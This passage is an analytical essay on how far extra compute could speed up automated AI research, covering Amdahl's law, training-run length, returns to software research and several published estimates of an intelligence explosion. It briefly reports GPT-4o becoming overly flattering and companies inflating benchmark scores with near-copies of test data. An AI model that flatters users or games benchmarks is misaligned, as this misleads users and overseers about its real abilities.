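Take a research cycle that runs from a new idea to a better model, and let p be the share of its time that ten times the compute makes ten times shorter. The rest keeps its old length, so

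speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/10)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the cycle that compute speeds up (p) | Ten times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The eightfold speed-up the forum reader expected is therefore possible only if delays take up less than 3% of the cycle. Parallelisation penalties lower the speed-up further. If ten times the chips make the computing only six times as fast, and computing takes up 90% of the cycle (p = 0.9), the overall speed-up is 4 instead of 5.3.

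The relevant value of p is the one after automation, which will be lower than today's. Suppose a company with human researchers spends 98 days of a 100-day cycle on thinking and computing, and two days waiting for results from outside. The wait would not seem like a bottleneck. If automation then makes the thinking and computing eight times as fast, those 98 days shrink to about 12, and the two-day wait becomes 14% of the cycle. Ten times the compute would then make research only 4.4 times as fast.

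### Training runs and long tasks

A large training run can take months. With ten times the chips, a company could finish a run of the same size in as little as a tenth of the time, or a run ten times larger in the same time, but not both. So far companies have mostly chosen larger runs. Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models have become about 20% longer each year since 2010, even though their compute grew more than fourfold a year.

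Faster progress should push companies towards shorter training runs. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why. A company that has to finish by a certain date can start early on the chips it has now, or start later on more and better chips. If the compute it can afford grows at a continuous rate of g per year, the run that uses the most compute lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI put g at 1.31, which is 3.7-fold growth a year, so the best length was about nine months. Better algorithms are another reason to start late. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the formula gives five months, and if software progress then becomes eight times as fast, it gives five weeks.

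Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much training time would slow AI progress driven by software improvements. It tentatively concludes that progress would still accelerate. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long if training runs initially last 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially last 30 days. These figures imply that a company that used extra chips to cut its initial runs from 100 days to 30 would make the same progress in about two thirds of the time.

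Some improvements don't need a new large training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an informal estimate from Anthropic that improving models after their initial training, for example with better tools and prompts, adds a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

Long tasks cause a different delay. Companies train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed, so a model learns nothing from a month-long task until the month is over. If the task is done entirely on a computer, a faster model shortens it. Greenblatt guesses that automated researchers would work at 50 times human speed, which would let them do a year's work in about a week.

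Long tasks also use more compute. One forum commenter estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre could generate 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in three months. That would be enough for 16 attempts at each of a billion tasks if each attempt took 20,000 tokens. If each attempt took 20 million tokens, it would be enough for only about a million tasks, and ten times the compute would raise that to ten million. But more compute would not shorten the wait to find out whether a new shop makes money or a patient recovers.

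### Users' reactions and human judgement

Some qualities of a model depend on what people think of it. *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became too flattering. The essay expresses doubt that AI supervisors could monitor this kind of quality.

AI systems have nevertheless taken over a lot of judging. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and train models to behave safely. With more chips, developers can run more of these judgements, but that doesn't correct a fault that all the AI judges share.

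To find such faults, a company still has to ask people. A large company can ask millions of users at once and get an answer within hours, so only effects that appear slowly take long to measure. User feedback also matters less to a company that mainly wants a better AI researcher, because it can check for itself whether its research is going well.

A company may want people to check results before it builds on them. If this review takes two days of every 20-day research cycle, ten times the compute makes research at most 5.3 times as fast. Toner and colleagues expect competition to leave less time for human review. Dropping the review would remove the delay but make harmful behaviour harder to notice.

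The Interconnects essay also argues more broadly that AI research is too messy to speed up very much. Researchers explore their data, follow hunches and sometimes get lucky. For example, a small set of artificial instruction-following data unexpectedly improved the mathematics and reasoning of a model called Tülu 3. Go programs became far better than people because they only had to deal with the game itself, and most AI research has no test of success as simple as winning a game.

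A commenter replied that *AI 2027*, the forecast the essay criticises, assumes AI systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. That is a good answer about speed, because AI systems that can do the messy work would do it on chips, so more chips should speed it up. The messiness is a better reason to expect full automation to arrive late than to doubt that more chips would help afterwards. *Lossy self-improvement*, a later essay from Interconnects, accepts that AI research is becoming much easier in many ways but still argues against a fast takeoff.

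### Fresh data and physical tests

Today's models need a lot of data to learn a job. One objection to an intelligence explosion is that companies would need millions of step-by-step records of people doing every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* answers that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. On this view, progress can accelerate without a growing supply of data.

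The quality of the data has to keep rising. Companies now rely on human experts for high-quality data, but experts can't supply examples of work better than any human's. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can already produce data of superhuman quality. The evidence that it can is strongest in areas such as games and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and weaker where people have to judge the answer themselves or wait to see how it turns out.

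Cunningham and colleagues cite two conflicting views of how much data matters. Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, so data shouldn't run short. Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. If Millidge is right, part of the gain that forecasters credit to algorithms came from people who wrote and selected data, and ten times the chips would achieve less than forecasters expect.

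AI systems may be able to do much of that work too. An employee of a leading AI company told Toner and colleagues' workshop that he had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand new practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. It is harder to tell how much the models learned from these environments.

Physical tests hardly matter for software research on existing chips, because researchers can try new code on the chips themselves. They matter more for designing new chips and for models that control machines or run laboratories. Roboticists already train many systems in simulation, and materials scientists are starting to use self-driving labs, which automate experiments. Toner and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how well either approach will work in other fields. Interconnects also points out that the real world keeps changing, so a model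 controlling physical systems would need constant retraining just to stay as good as it was.

### Working around the wait

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of a cycle happen one after another, but a company can work on other ideas while it waits. Suppose a cycle has 90 days of computing and 10 days of waiting, and the two can overlap completely. Tenfold compute then shortens the cycle from 90 days to 10, so research becomes 9 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times without overlap. With 80 days of computing and 20 of waiting, overlap raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4, because the wait still takes 20 days.

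Overlapping steps doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the last. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts need trial and error, and use each experiment to design the next. A company can sometimes get by with fewer rounds by testing hundreds of variants in each one. This uses chips to save time, but the company still has to wait for each round.

Researchers can also switch to work that requires less waiting, just as Davidson expects them to turn to methods that need little compute when chips are scarce. A company short of outside feedback can focus on improvements it can check internally.

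This strategy may work only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the software much faster than another. If two necessary parts of training use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

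### Models that learn only between releases

A commenter on Greenblatt's note about full automation thought it somewhat likely that automating research wouldn't speed it up at all. Today's models can use new information in the text they are given, but the commenter believed they acquire deep skills only through training, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Human researchers learn while they work on a problem, whereas a model might reason 200 times as fast but only with the skills it had when it was released.

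If research requires a long chain of new skills, AI researchers would then progress only as fast as new models are released. Suppose a problem takes five new skills, each of which depends on the one before, and a new model comes out every six months. The AI researchers would need two and a half years, however fast they think. People who could learn each skill in three months would finish in half the time.

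Greenblatt replied that this sounded like AI that had automated perhaps 98% of AI research, because it couldn't find new methods or make AI smarter in general. He also expected that any AI able to automate everything within the current approach would be at least decent at making significant advances, and could use them to get beyond its limits. The commenter insisted that the models would do all the research, including the search for new methods, but would be slow at the parts that require learning.

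Redwood Research's test for full automation supports Greenblatt's description. If people still learned faster than the models, a company that removed most of its staff would slow down and fail the test. But the commenter's problem would then arise earlier, because the company might need a new method of learning before it could pass. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would learn faster than human researchers, and so start a takeoff, by 2032–2033.

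The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic shows that models can speed up research even if they learn deep skills only in training. It doesn't settle the dispute, because people were still doing the learning between releases.

Even if the commenter is right, extra compute should help, because a company can use it to release models more often. If a six-month cycle consists of three months of training and three months of work that chips can't speed up, ten times the compute cuts the cycle to 3.3 months, so the company learns 1.8 times as fast.

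### What the workshop's experts disagreed about

*When AI Builds AI* is based on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts spent a day and a half discussing how far automation could go. Toner and colleagues found that those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

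| Picture of automation | What happens | What it implies for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, gains build on each other, and bottlenecks soon give way | Close to tenfold is possible |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but research yields too little to keep progress accelerating | A large speed-up is possible, but it may not last |
| Amdahl's law | AI never manages some of the tasks | The remaining human work sets a ceiling |
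| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | People remain a limit, but a moving one |

The last column is an inference from each picture, since the workshop was about automation and not the returns to compute.

Toner and colleagues list three possible bottlenecks: tasks that AI can't do, a shortage of compute, and a shortage of "last-mile" data, the large amounts of real-world data that a model may need for a particular job. Experts can interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. For example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard in 2025. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that models would catch up quickly.

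A rise in the share of tasks that AI does is just as ambiguous. It could mean that AI will soon do the rest, or that the tasks it does now are unusually easy to describe and check. In the second case, automation only gets the company to the difficult tasks sooner.

### Faster research without broader abilities

AI companies can easily collect data on AI research, because they do it every day. They have much less data on farming or medicine. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers, including farmers in Iowa, which Toner and colleagues cite as one way of dealing with the last-mile problem. They think a company could conceivably automate AI research completely and still lack the data to make its models useful in other fields.

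Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value but don't feed back into research. If a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, software progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, whatever happens to broad capabilities.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better software has to keep improving them. Suppose each 1% rise in efficiency increases the flow of improvements by 1.2%, but weakens the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. In the model, software progress accelerates because 1.2 is above 1, but progress in broad capabilities slows down because 1.2 minus 0.3 is 0.9, which is below 1.

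Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they call the clean division between the two a strong simplification. They expect the fastest progress in areas such as software, games and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Narrow progress could also spread, because an AI system trying to improve a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them, which would help with almost any job.

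Some experts at the workshop found it self-evident that AI capable of automating AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to need costly data collection and trial and error in each new field, which would delay its effects outside AI companies.

The distinction also affects how to measure a speed-up. According to Interconnects, companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to the test questions. Benchmark scores could therefore rise several times as fast as before while models improve much more slowly at work that no benchmark covers.

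## How long a speed-up lasts when ideas get harder to find

If ten times as many chips let an automated company find software improvements eight times as fast, it also uses up the easy ones eight times as fast. How long the faster pace lasts depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find and how much each one adds to the company's research capacity.

### The Jones model

Forecasters usually weigh these two effects with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. For AI software it becomes

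growth rate of software efficiency = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, R is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty from the discussion of full automation, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same effort improves it half as fast as before in percentage terms.

Ideas get harder to find because developers can discover each one only once and tend to find the easy ones early. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data. Cunningham and colleagues point to industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research.

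While software improves at a steady rate, the model gives a simple formula for r, the returns to software research:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency quadruples, r is 2, because software efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

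Once AI systems do the research, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With r = 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. With r = 2, it takes only 1.4 times as much work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With r = 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A parallelisation penalty makes these changes more gradual, but progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

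An r above 1 is therefore the condition for a software intelligence explosion. Under the formula, software would then become infinitely efficient in a finite time. The formula must therefore fail at some point, and modellers usually add an upper limit on efficiency.

But better software doesn't supply more chips for experiments. If research effort is a product of labour and experiment compute, with weight α on labour, then r with compute held fixed is only αλ/β, which is half of λ/β when the weights are equal.

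### What a one-time tenfold jump does

Suppose that an automated company's software follows

growth rate = k·C^0.9·S^(−0.3)

where C is compute and k is a constant. The exponent of 0.9 gives the nearly proportional returns that the forum reader expected. The exponent of −0.3 is the net result of having more AI researchers and facing harder problems. With equal weights for labour and experiments, it corresponds to an r of 0.6, so progress slows down over time.

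Ten times the compute multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.9, or 7.9, at every level of software. The company makes the same improvements in the same order, but 7.9 times faster.

We now assume that software efficiency normally triples each year, and that automation has raised the pace to five times normal by the time the chips arrive. The table shows progress in years at the normal pace.

| Time since the chips arrived | Progress without the jump | Progress with the jump | Ratio |
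|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 |
| Three months | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| One year | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Five years | 6.7 | 12.7 | 1.9 |

The company with the new chips starts 7.9 times faster than the other company but makes only 2.7 times as much progress in the first year. It makes the first three years' worth of progress, measured at the normal pace, in about six and a half weeks. From then on, it works on problems that the other company won't reach until its second year. By the end of the first year, its pace has fallen from 40 times normal to 2.8 times, while the other company's has fallen from 5 times normal to 1.9 times.

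The company's lead levels off at 6.3 normal years, which is a thousandfold advantage in software efficiency. At that point its next improvement is 1,000^0.3, or 7.9, times harder to find than the other company's, which cancels out the extra compute, so the two companies then advance at the same pace.

How much the jump achieves depends heavily on the exponent of S.

| Exponent of S | First year without the jump | First year with the jump | Ratio | Eventual lead |
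|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 39.7 years | 7.9 | Keeps growing |
| −0.1 | 4.0 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 18.9 years |
| −0.3 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 years |
| −0.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 years |

If the exponent is positive, the jump in compute makes the explosion happen sooner. At +0.1, software in the formula becomes infinitely efficient after 22 months without the new chips and after 12 weeks with them, though a real company would run into physical limits first.

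### Ten years in six months, eleven in twelve

Davidson made a similar point in his exchange with the forum reader. He wrote that extra chips might bring ten years of progress in six months instead of twelve. But he thought the company might still make only about eleven years of progress in the full twelve months, because progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1.

In Davidson's example, the company makes ten years of progress in the first half of the year and one in the second half. This slowdown is much sharper than in the worked example, where doubling the starting pace would raise the first year's progress from 3.0 normal years to 4.4. The worked example keeps the exponent constant, whereas in Davidson's model r keeps falling as software approaches its limits.

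Two forecasters can agree that ten times the compute makes research eight times as fast but disagree about how much progress the company will make in a year. Anyone who multiplies a whole year's progress by eight is assuming that the number of AI researchers grows at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision. In that data, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. The paper then adjusts this figure for the differences between past computer vision research and research at a company that has automated it.

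| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of AI researchers, because it also makes models better | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after a model's initial training | 4 |
| Hold compute for experiments fixed | 3 |
| Hold the scale of the hardware fixed | 1.7 |
| Let returns decline until 2030 as software improves | 1.2 |

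Most of these steps are judgements, and any of them could move r across the threshold. For example, without the increase for improvements after initial training, r would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up from automation.

They also estimated r from running costs alone, without converting better quality into extra researchers, and got 1 to 2. This range supports their view less than it seems to, because it leaves out the deductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware.

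In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. To guess how far away the limit is, they compare AI with human learning. A fully automated AI researcher might take 10^28 calculations to train, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of about four factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden allow for two to six, then add another four to ten because human learning is far from perfect. People take in little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden say that much of this estimate is guesswork.

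The simulations draw r, the initial speed-up, the distance to the limit and the exponent for parallel labour at random from their ranges. In about 60% of the runs, the company makes more than three years of AI progress in one year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten. In about 40% it makes three years of progress within four months. The 60% figure is close to the chance that r is above 1, but the two are different because a company can make three years of progress in one year with r below 1 if automation gives it a fast enough start.

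At the median values, the feedback from better software adds little. The pace peaks only about 30% above its starting level, because r drops below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit. If a year of overall progress counts as eight doublings of software, the formula gives a little over four years of progress in the first year. The initial eightfold speed-up alone would give four years if it lasted all year.

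If ten times the compute makes this median company 7.9 times faster from the start, the company makes about seven years of progress in the first year instead of four. The gain is smaller than in the worked example, a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.7, because the company gets close enough to the limit that r falls a lot.

The main simulations begin at full automation, but weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements by then. In a version where help from AI builds up over five years, the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But that version also begins with today's less advanced software, which gives it a higher r and more distant limits, so the increase doesn't show that using up easy improvements early is harmless.

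### When new chips make new ideas possible

Holding the scale of the hardware fixed lowers the estimate of r from 3 to 1.7, the largest cut in the series. Davidson and Houlden argue that each larger generation of hardware let researchers look for methods that work only at that scale, which nobody had searched for before. A company with fixed compute loses this source of new ideas, but regains it, at least for a while, if it gets ten times the chips.

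In the worked example, the difficulty of finding improvements depends only on how good the software already is. If a larger scale also makes new improvements possible, progress should slow down less after the jump than the example suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, further research doesn't raise capability until the company gets more chips. If A is at least ten times T, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability a hundredfold. One factor of ten comes directly from the added compute, and the other comes from algorithms that the company couldn't fully use before. Progress stops again when T stops growing.

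They doubt that compute would restrict research this strictly. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs only because their runs kept getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, developers could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do.

### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, separates two kinds of progress that the usual r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency.

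In his model, an explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the company still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, and the company gains no extra AI labour. In the long run, the slower of the two determines how fast research progresses.

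Tadepalli calculates the return to efficiency as a ratio of growth rates, like r. For efficiency, he gives half the weight to an estimate of how quickly it has become cheaper to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that estimate implies a 3.2-fold gain each year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the rest of the weight. Combined, they imply a 2.5-fold gain each year, against 2.4-fold growth in the staff of leading AI companies:

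0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The division uses logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the 2 times needed to double research effort again. In the model, lowering this return by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of the growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Since the tasks are complements, shrinking the human share greatly raises the ceiling on research. The resulting return to capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

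He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns are above 1, so software progress explodes | 49% |
| Efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
| Capability improves too slowly | 7% |
| Both improve too slowly | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency would be the limiting factor, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

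Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The estimates behind the average also vary widely. The GPQA figure alone would put the return to efficiency at 1.36, while an estimate that counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training would put it at 0.10.

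The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out compute for training and experiments, so, as Tadepalli says, it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion. Including experiment compute could greatly lower the return, r. If experiment compute gets Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, the logarithm of research inputs has grown by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. If experiment compute then stays fixed, only labour's one-third share feeds back into research, and r drops to 0.27.

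Tadepalli considers the model unsuitable for studying full automation because it always leaves some tasks to people. But it can be used to test whether automation is advancing and costs are falling fast enough for AI progress to accelerate before full automation.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent observed

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses:

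(software efficiency to research effort) × (research effort to capability) × (capability to software efficiency) > 1

The first response is the return to research. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, and the paper assumes that research effort has also tripled each year, so this return is 1. The last response is the index's gain from effective compute, which the paper estimates at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. To gain one point, a company therefore needs about 17% better software, which takes about 17% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 17% more productive. The paper gives this threshold as 15%, which is the same quantity in logarithms.

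One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

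The 9% is probably too high. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's productivity, which is only one input to research. Redwood Research's guess that AI had made Anthropic's labour 1.55 times as fast would give less than 3% per point.

The 15% could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which counts all parts of the software and has algorithms improving tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is then 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop isn't sustaining itself now, because the result depends on which estimate of software progress is right.

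The average could also hide a recent rise in how much each capability point speeds up research. A point probably adds more speed now than it did in early 2025, because newer models can take over larger pieces of research. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

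### Why the estimates disagree

The studies count different things as progress and assume different amounts of automation.

| Study | What has to improve | How much research AI does | Is experiment compute a limit? | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Software, measured in equally useful AI researchers | All of it | Yes | r = 1.2 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability, separately | A growing share | No | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability |
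| Cunningham and colleagues | Scores on a capability index | As much as in 2025–2026 | Not separately | A little over half the required feedback |

Davidson and Houlden's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues', because the feedback should be weaker while people still do much of the research. Automation could strengthen the feedback from half the required level to above it, but this is a prediction about systems that nobody has yet observed.

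Davidson and Houlden's r is close to Tadepalli's return to efficiency, but the two numbers don't confirm each other because they are calculated differently. Davidson and Houlden double their estimate because better training produces better models, then make large deductions for fixed compute. Tadepalli mostly measures how much less compute is needed to get the same result, and makes no such deductions.

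Compute for experiments causes an even larger disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI and finds that each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.3. After 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the paper assumes, progress reaches that speed in about 17 months.

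Ho and Whitfill used the same estimates to reach a much less dramatic conclusion. They calculate that r is only a third as large if two thirds of research effort comes from experiment compute and that compute stays fixed. The central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision then fall to 0.63 and 0.42, and progress slows down. Their adjustment assumes labour can partly replace compute. If the two are strong complements, progress slows even sooner.

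A shortage of experiments should lower r somewhat, but it is unclear by how much at an automated company, because the figure of two thirds comes from spending at companies where people do the research.

A one-time increase in chips only delays a chip shortage, because better software keeps adding AI researchers but not chips. Low estimates of r are therefore consistent with a large immediate speed-up that soon fades.

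### Experiments that could measure r

Better records from AI companies would narrow some of the ranges. Tadepalli most wants data on how quickly the most advanced models become cheaper to run at the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

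But records can't fully separate the effects of inputs that grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. They also suggest testing whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and repeating past improvements with controlled data to see how much of the gain came from the data. They acknowledge that tests at the largest scale need as much compute as a leading company's main training run, so few organisations could carry them out.

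Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute across research teams, which would be cheaper with AI researchers in place of people. Companies could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial that measures how much more productive researchers become when they get a slightly better model. This would test the 9% figure directly.

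A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that such experiments would add much to what machine-learning research already covers. The reader would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty with learning on the job. That would help forecast when full automation arrives, but it wouldn't show how quickly improvements get harder to find afterwards, which determines how long a speed-up lasts.

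METR measured a small version of this in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI agents tried to train NanoGPT, a small language model, faster. People who work on the same problem estimated that each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Beyond that point, giving the agents ten times the compute would have achieved almost nothing, while people could still make progress by spending more. The agents' result comes from a single run on a task that many people had already optimised, so it may be a poor guide to research where more easy improvements remain.

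## When compute keeps growing, or slows, after automation

Companies add chips every year, usually before the gain from the last batch has faded. Steady compute growth can therefore keep an automated company's progress above its old pace for as long as the growth continues, even if r, the returns to software research, is too low for software progress to accelerate by itself.

### Greenblatt's case without an explosion

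In *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up*, Greenblatt argues that automation would greatly speed up AI progress even without a software intelligence explosion. A company that automates its research gets a one-time gain in labour, which helps until the easier improvements run out. It also gets more from each increase in compute, because new chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

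He illustrates this with a run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly misses an explosion. In the year after full automation, the company makes a little over two years of progress, enough to go from AI that can do all AI research to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely. Over the same year, the factor by which AI speeds up software research rises from 24 to 270.

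The factor of 270 presumably compares the AI researchers with people working on the same problems without AI, and by then the problems would be so hard that people alone would barely advance. That would explain how such a large factor could be consistent with only two years of progress.

Greenblatt suspects that the model slightly underestimates the speed-up, because it lets the number and speed of AI systems affect only coding. It also leaves out switching to research that needs little compute. But a run that narrowly misses an explosion is close to the fastest outcome the model allows without one, so two years is a high figure for a company whose feedback loop is weak. When Greenblatt adjusted Forethought's simulation of an intelligence explosion so that earlier AI systems had already found some of the easy improvements, he got about 2.5 years of progress in the first year.

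A commenter doubted the one-time gain, arguing that researchers learn which experiments are worth running almost entirely from earlier experiments, so AI researchers with the same chips would have little more to learn from than people did. The commenter also suggested that AI coders could get around this by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers by studying the records of every experiment in the company, whereas people see only some of them. The objection is weaker against the second half of Greenblatt's case, since new chips allow new experiments.

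### Forethought's calculator

Davidson built Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* to put a number on this argument. Since r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research inputs, and those inputs are labour and compute,

software growth before automation = r × (α·gL + (1 − α)·gC)

Here gL is the growth rate of research labour, gC is the growth rate of compute, and α is the weight of labour.

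After automation, research labour runs on chips, so its growth depends on gC instead of gL. The symbol γ is the number of times research labour doubles when compute doubles once. If the company only runs more copies of the same model, γ is 1. Forethought describes γ as the effect of training compute on each researcher's productivity, but multiplies it by gC to get the growth of the whole workforce, so γ must also include the extra copies.

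Better software also adds AI researchers. Suppose α × r is 0.6. One doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers the company can run, and they produce another 0.6 of a doubling. That in turn leads to 0.36 of a doubling, then 0.22, and so on. The whole series adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 doublings. In general,

software growth after automation = r × (α·γ·gC + (1 − α)·gC) / (1 − αr)

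The formula holds only if αr is below 1. Above 1, each round of the series is larger than the last, and software progress explodes. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 is for fixed compute, so it corresponds to αr here and lies outside the calculator's range, which covers only cases without a software explosion.

Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs gave a software speed-up of 3.3. With software and compute contributing equally to AI progress, Forethought gives the overall speed-up as 2.1. Round numbers that aren't necessarily Davidson's reproduce the result:

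- Compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings (gC = 2).
- Before automation, useful research labour doubles each year (gL = 1).
- Labour and compute have equal weights (α = 0.5).
- r is 1.2, so αr is 0.6.
- Extra chips only add copies (γ = 1).

Before automation, software then doubles 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times a year. After automation, AI labour and compute both double twice a year, which would make software double 2.4 times a year. Feedback from better software raises this to 2.4 / 0.4 = 6 doublings a year, about 3.3 times the rate before automation.

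These inputs also show why each increase in compute achieves more after automation. A doubling of compute eventually leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency with a fixed human staff, but three with AI researchers.

### Why Davidson's earlier estimate was higher

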